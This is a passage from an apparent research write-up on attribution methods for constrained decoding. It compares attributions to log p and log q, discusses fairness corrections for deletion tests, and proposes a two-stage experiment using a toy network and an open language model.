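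Huang and Chan are mainly concerned with a different source of unfairness. Deleting whole words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so some tests instead keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise set it to zero. A method that gives every token a high score then keeps more of the prompt, which alone can make it look better. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens.

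Comparisons between log p and log q need a similar correction. An attribution to log q may give the format instructions scores near zero, so a soft test would keep less of the prompt for log q than for log p. In an ordinary deletion test, the equivalent correction is to remove the same number of tokens for both targets.

Deletion tests also favor attributions computed by deletion, because the test repeats the operation that produced the scores. A stronger test needs inputs whose effects are known independently.

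### An experiment that would measure the disagreement

An experiment could use two kinds of input, one that affects only the format and one that affects only the value. It would compute attributions to log p and log q for the same outputs, then test each attribution by the change in both log p and log q. The experiment would work best in two stages, starting with a small network in which the correct answer is certain.

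Bin Zaqy and Bent's artificial images suggest how to build that network. One branch reads the review and produces a probability for each permitted label, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The other branch reads the instructions and produces a single number, g. The logit of each label is the logarithm of its probability plus g, and the forbidden tokens have fixed logits. The log-sum over the labels is then exactly g, so

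log p(label) = log q(label), which depends only on the review, + log Z, which depends only on the instructions.

The review should get the same credit under both targets, and the instructions should get credit only under log p. Any credit a method gives the instructions under log q is an error. Letting the two branches share features, as Bin Zaqy and Bent did, would show whether the difference between the targets shrinks when the information is mixed.

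The second stage would use an open language model that writes a JSON object with one label. Each prompt would contain passages of equal length that the experimenter can swap:

- To change the format, replace "Return only the label" with "Reply to the customer, then give the label".
- To change the value, replace "the refund was quick" with "the refund was slow".

Any passage in ordinary language could affect both Z and q, so the experimenter should check on a separate set of reviews that the format swap changes Z and leaves q nearly the same, and that the value swap changes q and leaves Z nearly the same. The second condition is harder to meet because a strong cue for one label can also raise Z, as in the review-word example. Reporting the remaining side effects would show how well the comparison separates changes in Z from changes in q.

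The experiment should include at least two attribution methods, because the method can matter as much as the target. In one of the route-planning networks that Afifi studied, gradients assigned most of the attribution to capacity and demand, but Integrated Gradients assigned the largest share to delivery windows. Running each method twice on the same target, with a different number of steps or different replacement text, would show how much disagreement comes from the method alone.

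The results should be grouped by Z, since the mask removes more probability when Z is low. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the limiting case in which the model gives no probability to forbidden tokens anywhere along the correct output, so the constraint has no effect. At the other extreme, Reddy and colleagues show a toy example in which Z is below 0.53 at every step and near zero for the first tokens of the schema. We can't infer from one example how common such values are at the steps where the model chooses a label.

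It is better to vary Z by using the same review with several instructions that range from strict to vague. Comparing prompts that happen to have high and low Z would be misleading, because their reviews might also differ in difficulty. Z alone doesn't determine how far the explanations diverge, so each result should also include (1 − Z) / (1 − p(y)), which is the forbidden tokens' share of the probability on all tokens other than the chosen one.

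The main results for each group would be the correlation between the two rankings, the format passages' share of credit, and a two-by-two table of deletion tests like the one above. If the rankings agree almost as well as repeated runs on the same target, even at low Z, the choice between log p and log q matters little for such tasks. If the format passages get much more credit under log p as Z falls, and each ranking does better only on its own test, people will need to choose the target carefully. If the log q ranking does worse even on its own test, that would point to a problem with the attribution method.

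Code allows a cleaner comparison because the constraint can change while the prompt stays the same. For the earlier program that uses `prices`, an experimenter could calculate q under both the syntax-only grammar and the checker that also rejects undefined names. Any attribution to log p would be the same in both cases, so every difference in the attribution to log q would come from the tokens that the stricter checker removed.
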